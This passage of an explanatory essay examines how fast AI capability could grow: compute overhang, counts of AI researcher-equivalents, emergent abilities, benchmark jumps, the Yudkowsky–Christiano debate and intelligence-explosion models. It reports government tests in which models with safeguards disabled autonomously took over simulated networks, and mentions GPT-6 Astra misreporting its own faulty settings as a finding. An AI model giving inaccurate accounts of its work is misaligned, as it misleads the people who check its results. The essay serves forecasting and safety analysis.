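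Even if all the chips are busy, they may be doing far less than they could with better software. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, from the If Anyone Builds It site, the companion to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, notes that a modern data center uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. An AI that at first needed a large share of the world's computers might find algorithms that let the same computers run a thousand of its successors. The comparison with the body shows that physics allows great efficiency, but it doesn't show how soon anyone, human or machine, could program chips to achieve it.

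### Hardware that accumulates during a pause

Opponents of a pause in AI development sometimes argue that it would make the eventual jump in AI capability worse. If developers stop training larger models but factories keep making chips, the first training run after the pause could be far bigger than the last one before it. On this argument, using new hardware as it arrives is safer because society can adjust gradually.

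The size of the jump after a pause in training depends on how much chip purchases slow during it. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. If it tripled again in each year of a two-year pause, a developer with a constant share could restart with a training run nine times as large. Without the pause, fivefold yearly growth would have made its runs 25 times as large by then. So the pause would delay progress and compress some of it into a shorter period, but it would not put AI ahead of where it would otherwise have been. The jump would be smaller if companies bought fewer chips because they had no new models to train, though chip sales might hardly slow if demand for existing models kept growing.

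An AI Impacts article found no clear example of a comparable surge in other technologies, according to PulseAugur's *AI safety researchers debate hardware overhang risk from paused development*. This is a reason to doubt that such surges are common, though few technologies depend as heavily on one fast-improving input as AI does on chips.

Sam Altman gave this argument in 2023 as a reason for OpenAI to move quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares call it a hollow excuse on their site, because Altman then rushed to build far more computing hardware, adding to the stock he had warned about. They also doubt that using all the hardware would keep change gradual, since the step from chimpanzee to human intelligence was smooth yet too quick for other animals to adapt to.

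The argument about a pause is sound, but the risk is conditional and fairly easy to foresee. People would know that a pause was in force, and they could count the chips being made. A government that feared a jump when the pause ended could limit how quickly training runs grew afterwards.

### How many copies a training cluster can run

Even with no pause and no idle machines, a developer that has just trained a model has the hardware to run a great many copies of it, because training a model takes far more compute than running one copy. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As a rule of thumb, training takes about three times as many operations per token as generating text. A cluster that trained a model on 15 trillion tokens in three months could generate about 45 trillion tokens in the next three, or 500 billion a day. It would generate fewer in practice,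 because chips usually run less efficiently when generating text.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, turn tokens into workers. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. They estimate that OpenAI alone has enough compute for running models to generate about 10^13, or ten trillion, tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 5 × 10^5, or 500,000, tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. The division is:

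10^13 tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers

This is 20 million researcher-equivalents at one company. Chan and colleagues allow that the number of tokens per researcher-day could be ten times higher or lower, so the range is 2 million to 200 million. By the same conversion, the training cluster in the example above would supply up to a million researcher-equivalents.

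The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, a rough calculation from October 2025 that estimated 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. It estimated OpenAI's daily token output in two ways. The first used OpenAI's computing capacity for running models, equal to about 480,000 H100s, which could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day at GPT-5's probable size. The second used about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day, plus use by other companies' software, to reach an estimate of about 20 trillion.

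The conversion from tokens to workers is much less certain. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, OpenAI's output would equal that of 80 million workers. But on software tasks GPT-5 used 100,000 to a million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, which implies 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Dividing the company's computing power by an estimate of the brain's, much as Moravec did, gives 100,000.

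These figures are estimates of how many workers the hardware could run if the software were good enough, not of how many people's work today's AI can do. The benchmark runs also don't guarantee that 500,000 tokens from an AI match a day of a good researcher's work. OpenAI already uses its machines to serve customers, so running the full 20 million would mean turning off ChatGPT. A tenth of the capacity would still run 2 million, compared with the thousands of researchers that frontier companies now employ.

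### If expert-level AI costs more to run

Chan and colleagues state their most important assumption, that expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as today's systems. It may well cost more, because the newest abilities have tended to become more expensive even as older ones become cheap, and a model that reasons for longer uses more tokens.

If an expert-level AI researcher took 100 times as much computing power to run, the central estimate would fall to 200,000, with a range of 20,000 to 2 million. Even the bottom of this range is about twice the total staff of the frontier labs, which Epoch AI put at around 10,000 in 2025, many of them not researchers. If it took 10,000 times as much, the central estimate would fall to about 2,000, fewer than the labs' human staff. One company could therefore run a large research workforce even if the estimate of the computing power each AI researcher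 needs is far too low.

The extra cost would also shrink. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold extra cost disappears in about 22 months, and a ten-thousandfold one in three years and seven months. Chan and colleagues cite falls of 9- to 900-fold a year for particular levels of ability, which would remove a hundredfold cost in about eight months to two years. Some of the fall comes from cheaper hardware rather than better software. If the first expert-level AI were extremely expensive, it would stay rare for months or years, which is the software-first case that AI Impacts described. If it cost only as much to run as today's AI, there would be no such interval.

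A company could also use the hardware to run AIs faster. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent AIs at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its compute. This is a scenario that assumes large efficiency gains first, not an estimate of what existing machines can do. It is relevant to Sandberg's point about serial work because a researcher who thinks 50 times faster can speed up steps that a bigger team cannot divide.

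If Christiano is right, this capacity would still exist, but the jump would look different. By the time a model reaches expert level, its developer will already be running huge numbers of slightly weaker ones, as OpenAI does now. The number of copies need not jump from zero to 20 million, but their quality can rise within days as the new version replaces the old on the same machines. How sudden that seems depends on whether a slightly better model is only slightly more useful or can do whole kinds of work that the previous one couldn't.

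## How steady progress can produce sudden abilities

A small improvement in a model can make it far more useful for tasks with many steps that all have to go right. Suppose a model gets each step right 95% of the time. It completes a 100-step task with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. At 99% reliability per step, the probability is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A gain of four percentage points per step can therefore look like a sudden new ability to someone who only measures whether the whole task gets done.

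In the table below, the error rate halves from each row to the next.

| Errors per step | Success on a 100-step task | Length of task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.02% | 8 steps |
| 4% | 1.7% | 17 steps |
| 2% | 13% | 34 steps |
| 1% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 0.5% | 61% | 138 steps |
| 0.25% | 78% | 277 steps |

The last column, a toy version of the time horizon, doubles with every row, so a forecaster could easily extend it. The middle column stays near zero at first, then climbs steeply and levels off. It climbs fastest when the error rate is about one divided by the number of steps, or 1% for a 100-step task.

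In real work, some steps are harder than others, and a careful worker can go back and fix mistakes. A model that errs on 5% of steps but catches and repairs four out of five errors has an effective error rate of 1%. Learning to check its own work would therefore raise its chance of completing a 100-step task from 0.6% to 37%, even if it made as many initial errors as before. Mollick found that Fable 5.2 lacked this ability.

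### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued for years about whether sudden abilities are real or just an effect of how people score tests. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models lack it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In one of their examples, arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero across a wide range of sizes, then improved sharply at around 2 × 10^22 operations of training compute.

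Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). The usual arithmetic test gives credit only if every digit is right, so a five-digit answer is a five-step task like the one above. When they counted wrong digits instead, the sudden gain became gradual. When they asked many more questions, they found that small models that had seemed to score zero were right slightly more often than chance. In a large collection of language tasks called BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. Schaeffer and his colleagues also made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

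Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual improvement, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Later work partly supported each side. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain level. This remained true with graded scoring, so the choice of metric does not explain every threshold.

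In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues looked for a way to predict when models would cross a threshold. They gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear at a smaller scale than usual. From the pattern, they could predict when ordinary models would acquire it, in the best cases using models trained with a quarter of the compute. With training compute growing fivefold a year, a fourfold increase takes about ten months. But the method works only if researchers already know which ability to look for and have a test for it.

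### Dangers that are all or nothing

Schaeffer and colleagues gave forecasters a good reason to prefer graded scores, but many real outcomes are all-or-nothing. An intruder who completes 31 of the 32 steps needed to take over a company's network has not taken it over. If a harm has a threshold, the all-or-nothing score describes it, and the graded score is useful mainly for estimating when the harm will become possible.

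The threshold also depends on what happens after a failure. If an attacker can fail unnoticed and easily try again, a 0.6% chance of success is already dangerous, because a hundred independent attempts would succeed at least once about 45% of the time. A laboratory that tested the same model ten times would have a 94% chance of seeing no successes, and might well conclude that the model lacked the ability. But if the first failure alerts the defenders, an attacker needs high reliability, so the model becomes dangerous later and more suddenly.

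### The jump that came with reasoning models

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: Epoch's general capability index, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The study fitted eight kinds of curve to the early results and checked how well each predicted later results, mainly over the following six months. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which resembles a singularity because it reaches infinity on a finite date.

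On the first three measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher, indicating a one-off jump, and rose roughly two to three times as fast. The jump adds to the earlier finding by Ho, Denain and colleagues, who had less data and found mainly a steeper trend. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

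The cause is also uncertain. Around the time models began to write out their reasoning, developers also started using much more compute to run them and more reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards successful answers. Each of these changes could plausibly help a model find and fix its own errors, which would greatly improve its performance on long tasks.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on such conditions. Also, only about a year of WeirdML results predate reasoning models, too little to reveal a change reliably. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and so reward good ones automatically. They are not good evidence that judgment or writing sped up as much.

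### An unfamiliar game, from under 1% to 70%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then reach that goal. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, scored 7.8% on the official setup (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. Mowshowitz, quoting ARC Prize, gives 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

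Treated as a chance of success, the score gives odds of about 1 to 199 in March, 1 to 12 with GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 to 1 in September. The odds rose about 17-fold in the first interval and 20-fold in the second. Measured by these multiples, GPT-5.6 Sol was already roughly halfway from the March result to the September one, although its score of 7.8% was easy to dismiss as failure.

The test setup made as much difference as a new model. On the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes down. An adapted setup for OpenAI's models also preserves their hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with the adapted setup. GPT-6.2 Astra's reached 100%, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra's score also depended heavily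 on how long it reasoned before acting, and fell to 17.5% at the low reasoning setting. On the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. In *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, OpenAI had earlier blamed much of GPT-5.6 Sol's trouble on a setup that discarded its reasoning and cut off older parts of its history.

A model may already have most of an ability but be unable to show it until someone improves the software around it. That improvement needs no training run, and people tracking the growth of compute would not see it.

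Performance on the games also has a threshold. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected AI to need many more moves than people even when it won. Instead, its researchers saw "a more binary-like pattern", in which a frontier model that has worked out the rules generally plays about as efficiently as a person. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on nearly every level. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics soon after publishing, so the finer details are less certain. The games are also small and fully predictable, with fixed goals, and ARC Prize does not take the result as proof of AGI.

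### Simulated networks, from April to December

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated company networks on their own. One test, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, from first looking around the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results from April, including both the average number of steps each model completed and how often it finished. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished, while Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to finish, doing so in three of its ten runs.

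The multi-step formula fits these figures fairly well. If every step is equally hard and a run ends at the first failure, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps implies 95.3% reliability per step and Mythos Preview's average of 22 implies 97.6%, so the error rate fell by about half. The formula predicts full success in about 22% of Opus 4.6's runs and 46% of Mythos Preview's. AISI saw somewhat fewer successes, with none for Opus 4.6 and three in ten for Mythos Preview. The later steps may be harder than the early ones, or the difference may be due to chance, since ten runs is a small sample.

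AISI gave the models network access and told them to attack. The network had no defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a later version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten runs. It was also the first model to beat a second simulation, of an industrial control system, which it did in three of ten attempts.

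For its next test, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 out of 11 completed runs, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per success. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168.

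The conditions favored the attacker. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. The network was smaller than most corporate networks, with no cloud systems, and had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though no passwords. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models in effect began with a foothold in the network. The results therefore don't show that either model could break into a well-defended company from outside, or avoid being caught. But if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, the error doesn't explain why it failed and its successors did not.

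A graded test of the same two generations shows a large improvement, but one far smaller than the change from no successes to success every time. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category. On a separate test of complete attacks, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%.

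AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer", even though it had measured these abilities since 2023 and had revised its forecasts upward several times during the year. Forecasting is difficult partly because hacking ability can improve without developers aiming for it. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI considers the ability increasingly a by-product of general gains in programming and in working independently.

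### Yudkowsky against Christiano

Paul Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of any powerful AI will come first. If this holds at every level of capability, it would rule out the most extreme surprises. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks it fails at the most important step. The two debated this at length in 2021, in conversations that MIRI published.

Yudkowsky's main example is the difference between people and other apes. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of ours and is made of the same kinds of parts, but chimpanzees have far less than a third of our technology, and none that would have warned an observer about cities and rockets. Evolution works in small steps, yet a modest change in the brain produced an enormous change in ability. Yudkowsky expects something similar in AI, with systems of limited use followed quickly by one that can outthink everybody.

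Christiano answers that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing, not for engineering, so their brains are a poor guide to the best that a brain of that size could do at science. AI companies do select for useful work and make money from each improvement, so he expects them to sell weaker versions first. He has also made a testable prediction that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. His "slow" takeoff would still be far faster than any economic growth in history.

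Yudkowsky replies that this credits the industry with too much foresight, since companies can exploit an opportunity only if they know it exists. He also expects regulation and slow adoption to keep AI's economic effects small until very late, so the four-year doubling might never come. He distrusts smooth curves drawn in hindsight, because someone who knows the outcome can nearly always find a measure that rose steadily. GPT-3's error at predicting text followed the existing trend, but no one could tell from the trend which new tasks the model would be able to do.

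The main question is whether the weaker versions are useful and visible enough to change what people do before the strong version arrives. The comparison with apes shows that a small change in design can have huge effects, but it is one case, and Christiano's point about selection is a good reason not to apply it directly to AI. His argument is strongest where many companies compete to sell something they can measure, and weaker for abilities that nobody is trying to sell, such as breaking into networks.

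Christiano and Yudkowsky did put numbers on their disagreement about one nearer event, whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. The result favors Yudkowsky by a factor of about two, which is weak evidence, and an ability can arrive early without arriving suddenly.

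Zero Energy is a more useful case because it partly supports both of them. The slightly worse version did come first, when Mythos Preview beat a weaker network in April and AISI published the result. But of the three models AISI tried on the harder network, one always failed and the other two always succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were released only about two months apart. AISI had seen the weaker version, built a harder test because of it, and was still surprised. Christiano's argument gives a reason to expect a predecessor, but no way to predict how many months will pass between the two or whether people will draw the right conclusion from the first.

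Steady progress can also look sudden to people who see only the finished product. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo may have improved quite steadily inside the company, but most people learned of it only shortly before it beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

### How often other technologies have jumped

The history of technology gives a rough idea of how common abrupt progress is. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) studied 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, a new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in five, or a jump of 95 years. The study called a jump large if it reached 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear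 enough to make the break unmistakable.

They found 14 jumps that were both large and robust, in 12 of the 38 trends, and traced them to ten events. Nuclear weapons advanced the energy released per unit of weight by about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, though they were not clearly better in energy per dollar. The 1858 telegraph cable advanced the speed of messages across the Atlantic by about 2,000 years of progress. Penicillin did not produce a jump of even ten years in American deaths from syphilis.

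These figures probably exaggerate how common jumps are. The researchers looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, and AI Impacts (2019) acknowledges that they followed no formal procedure for choosing them. The 32% of trends with a large, robust jump is best read as a loose upper limit for technology in general. Many of the sources are also unreliable, although Grace (2020), the project's lead researcher, writes in her summary, *Discontinuous progress in history*, that she would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three events. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey, found "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. It assumes that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would give a rate of 8%.

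The choice of curve matters here, as it did for emergent abilities. The size of the Royal Navy's largest warships shows eleven jumps, each of ten or more years' worth of expected progress, when compared with a linear or exponential trend, but none when compared with a hyperbolic one.

Two of the trends concern AI, and neither jumped by as much as ten years. In image recognition, the neural network AlexNet had a famous win in 2012, though the earlier trend rests on only two years of competition results. In chess, the rating of the best program rose without such a jump from 1984 to 2018. But a steady rise in ratings can abruptly change who wins. By the standard formula, a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect about 9% of the points in a match, and one rated 400 above about 91%. As programs climbed steadily through that range, human champions went from nearly always winning to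 nearly always losing.

Some jumps were also followed by faster progress than before. The airspeed record rose by 16 miles per hour a year before a British jet broke it in 1956, and by 129 a year afterward. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the discovery of one such material in 1987, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterward. Reasoning models fit this pattern on a much smaller scale.

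For AI, though, the largest problem with this base rate is that it measures jumps in years of progress and AI Impacts counted only those of ten years or more. That threshold suits trends that move slowly over centuries. If effective compute grows fiftyfold a year, ten years of progress is a factor of about 10^17, and no plausible discovery would bring that at once. The study would leave out a two-year jump, even one equal to all the progress between December 2024, when the first reasoning models were three months old, and December 2026.

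## When AI does the research: the software feedback loop

AI companies increasingly use AI to do AI research, which could speed up software progress without any single discovery as important as the transformer. AI systems write code, run experiments and study the results. Some of that work produces better software, such as cleaner data or a training method that needs less compute. The developer uses it to build an improved AI, which then works on the next round of research. That round starts with more research capacity, because the same chips can run more copies of an AI that needs less compute, and each copy of a more capable AI does better research.

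Other technologies have similar loops. As Chan and colleagues point out, better chips run better chip-design tools. But a new chip takes years to manufacture and install, and the tools do only part of the design work. New AI software can be used almost immediately, and AI's share of the research is growing.

The loop can still slow to a stop. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each one takes more work than the last. Progress speeds up only if the workforce grows faster than the work gets harder.

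### How much of the research AI already does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from the low single digits in January 2025. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. An agent-workday is eight hours of an AI agent's running time. Until June, the agents had worked fewer total workdays than the staff.

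None of these figures measures how much faster research is going. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as without any AI, and the company thinks the real gain was somewhat smaller. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic's August risk report said that AI had made its research as a whole significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

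OpenAI's figure has a different weakness, which is that an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end counts for as much as one that solves the problem. More than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. The number of experiments per OpenAI researcher also reached a record in August, but the researchers had much more compute. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind these measures.

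Simple arithmetic shows how large the lag can be. Suppose AI fully automates tasks that take up 26% of working time, and people do the rest at their old speed. The work then takes 74% as long, so research goes 1.35 times as fast. Automating half of the work would double the speed, automating 90% would raise it tenfold, and automating 99% would raise it a hundredfold. In practice, AI also helps with the tasks that people keep, and the supply of chips limits the total speedup. Still, AI's share of the work can rise steadily for years with little effect on the pace of research, and then have a very large effect as the last human tasks disappear.

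Those last tasks mostly require judgment, such as deciding which problem to work on and which results to trust. AI is already very good at reaching a goal that someone else has set. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. The average speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

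Anthropic has also tried to measure its models' judgment. Its researchers found 129 moments in real work sessions when a person had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, compared the model's choice with the person's. It preferred the model's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. The later model did better, but the test doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than the staff, because the researchers picked moments when the staff had chosen badly.

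In another project, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, which cost about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) warns that such reports are biased toward successes and therefore hard to generalize from.

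Anthropic argues that judgment may matter less than it seems, because important new ideas come years apart and most progress in between is incremental. Developers make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it, and Anthropic says AI does this work well. That is plausible for fixing what breaks, but AI also made mistakes in incremental work in Epoch AI's office tests, where GPT-6 Astra reported its own faulty settings as a finding about other models. AI workers that make many such mistakes need people to check their work, and people can read only a limited number of reports a day.

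### Two versions of the loop

Suppose AI eventually takes over all of the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses a toy model to show how the loop could then either fade or explode. In the model, a fixed set of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. The next doubling takes more papers, because the easy ideas have already been found.

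Each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last in the version that fades, but only one and a half times as many in the version that explodes.

| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Fading: papers needed | Fading: months | Exploding: papers needed | Exploding: months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
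| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.75 | 0.8 |

Research gets harder in both versions. The outcome depends on whether the number of papers needed for each doubling grows by more or less than a factor of two, since the workforce doubles each time. If the factor is exactly two, every doubling takes two months and progress continues at a steady exponential rate. In the exploding version, even an endless series of doublings would take only eight months in total. This is physically impossible, as are the shrinking doublings Aaronson described, which add up in the same way.

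Researchers summarize this balance in a number called the returns to research effort, or r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. In the fading version r is about 0.63, and in the exploding version it is about 1.7. When r is 1, the harder research and the larger workforce cancel out.

### The standard model

The usual mathematical model comes from the economics of innovation. Let A stand for the quality of the software and E for the amount of research labor. The speed at which A rises is:

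dA/dt = A^(1−b) × E^l

The exponent l measures how much extra researchers help. At l = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If they duplicate one another's work, l is below 1. The exponent b measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If b were zero, a workforce of fixed size would improve the software by the same percentage every year. If b is positive, that percentage shrinks as the software gets better.

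Full automation changes E. If software that is twice as good runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, then E is proportional to A, or E = kA for some constant k. Putting that into the equation gives:

dA/dt = k^l × A^(1+l−b)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is what people mean by the pace of progress:

(dA/dt) ÷ A = k^l × A^(l−b)

If l is larger than b, the exponent l − b is positive, and the growth rate rises as the software improves. The growth rate falls if l is smaller than b and stays the same if they are equal. Since r is l divided by b, these cases correspond to r above, below and equal to 1.

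Chan and colleagues work through an example with l = 1.40 and b = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. The difference between the exponents is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, software quality has to double about 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, which is equivalent to the sixfold yearly gain that Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated. They round up to nine doublings and add up the times:

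4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

After that, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

If the two exponents are swapped, so that l = 1.01 and b = 1.40, r falls to about 0.72 and the loop fades, with each doubling taking 31% longer than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 5.9 and the ninth 39. All nine take about twelve and a half years, by which time progress has slowed to about a tenth of its starting pace. The table shows how much the software improves in each case, starting from the same pace.

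| r | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 2.6-fold | 13-fold | about 1,900-fold |
| 1 | 2.5-fold | 6.3-fold | 16-fold |
| 0.72 | 2.4-fold | 4.7-fold | 7.9-fold |

After six months, the three cases are almost the same. Estimates of software progress are too imprecise for outsiders to tell the cases apart, and perhaps too imprecise for people inside the company. After a year the difference is clear, but by then the explosive case is only seven months from the point where the formula gives infinite quality.

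The example's figure of 17 months is uncertain for two reasons. First, r determines whether progress speeds up, but not how quickly. Halving both exponents leaves r at 1.39, but the tenfold acceleration then takes 32 months. Second, the value of 1.40 for l is suspiciously high, because it means that twice as many researchers would make progress more than twice as fast. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose work supplied the exponents, call such values unrealistic. They think the data are too poor to estimate each exponent separately, but hope the ratio is more reliable.

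The other is the starting pace. Chan and colleagues start from today's pace of software progress, even though full automation would give a company the equivalent of millions of researchers. Eth and Davidson guess that the first doubling would take a month or two. If it took one month, the tenfold acceleration in the example would arrive in less than four months.

Even if the feedback loop fades, a fast start could bring large gains. Eth and Davidson calculate that with r at 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The five doublings would bring a gain of about 30-fold in a little under a year, which they describe as roughly comparable to the current yearly improvement in the best AI systems, including hardware growth. So an r below 1 would not by itself prevent a very fast year, which would come when AI could already do everything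 its developers can.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) doubt that the equation holds at such speeds. Economists developed it for whole economies, where the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few percent a year. The equation also puts no limit on how many people can usefully work at once, so with enough researchers it gives infinite progress almost immediately. But even an infinite number of brilliant researchers would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

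The step from A to E is uncertain too. If better software only lets AI run on less compute, E is proportional to A, because the same chips can run proportionally more copies. But much software progress makes AI more capable, and no one knows how many ordinary researchers one more capable researcher is equivalent to. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinite copies of GPT-2 would achieve little. If a great researcher can do what no number of mediocre ones can, the model underestimates the strength of the loop. But intelligence may have grown much more slowly than effective compute, in which case returns measured in intelligence would be lower.

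### Estimates of r

Researchers have to estimate r from the period when people did the research. If software quality and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort, both measured on a logarithmic scale. If software quality doubles every time research effort doubles, r is 1.

Ho and Whitfill did this for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning. They measured research effort by the number of published papers, and used existing estimates of how quickly the compute needed to achieve the same results had fallen. Their central estimates, from 1.2 to 1.9, are all above the threshold of 1, but the 90% intervals are wide. The interval for language models, the field with the highest central estimate, is 1.07 to 3.21, just above the threshold. The other two intervals, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71,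 extend below it.

Earlier estimates by Epoch AI, which Eth and Davidson collected, are just as scattered: 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method for planning and scheduling), 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles and 0.8 for computer chess. Chess has the best data, because the ratings of chess programs show how much they improved each year, while for the other AI fields researchers have only an average rate. The chess estimate is below the threshold, but chess programs have less in common with today's AI than image recognition does.

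Counting papers is a crude way to measure research. The count for language models leaves out image recognition research that later helped language models, including a method of connecting network layers that is now used in the transformer. If the missing research grew more slowly than the counted research, true effort grew more slowly than the count, and r should be higher.

### How growing compute inflates the estimates

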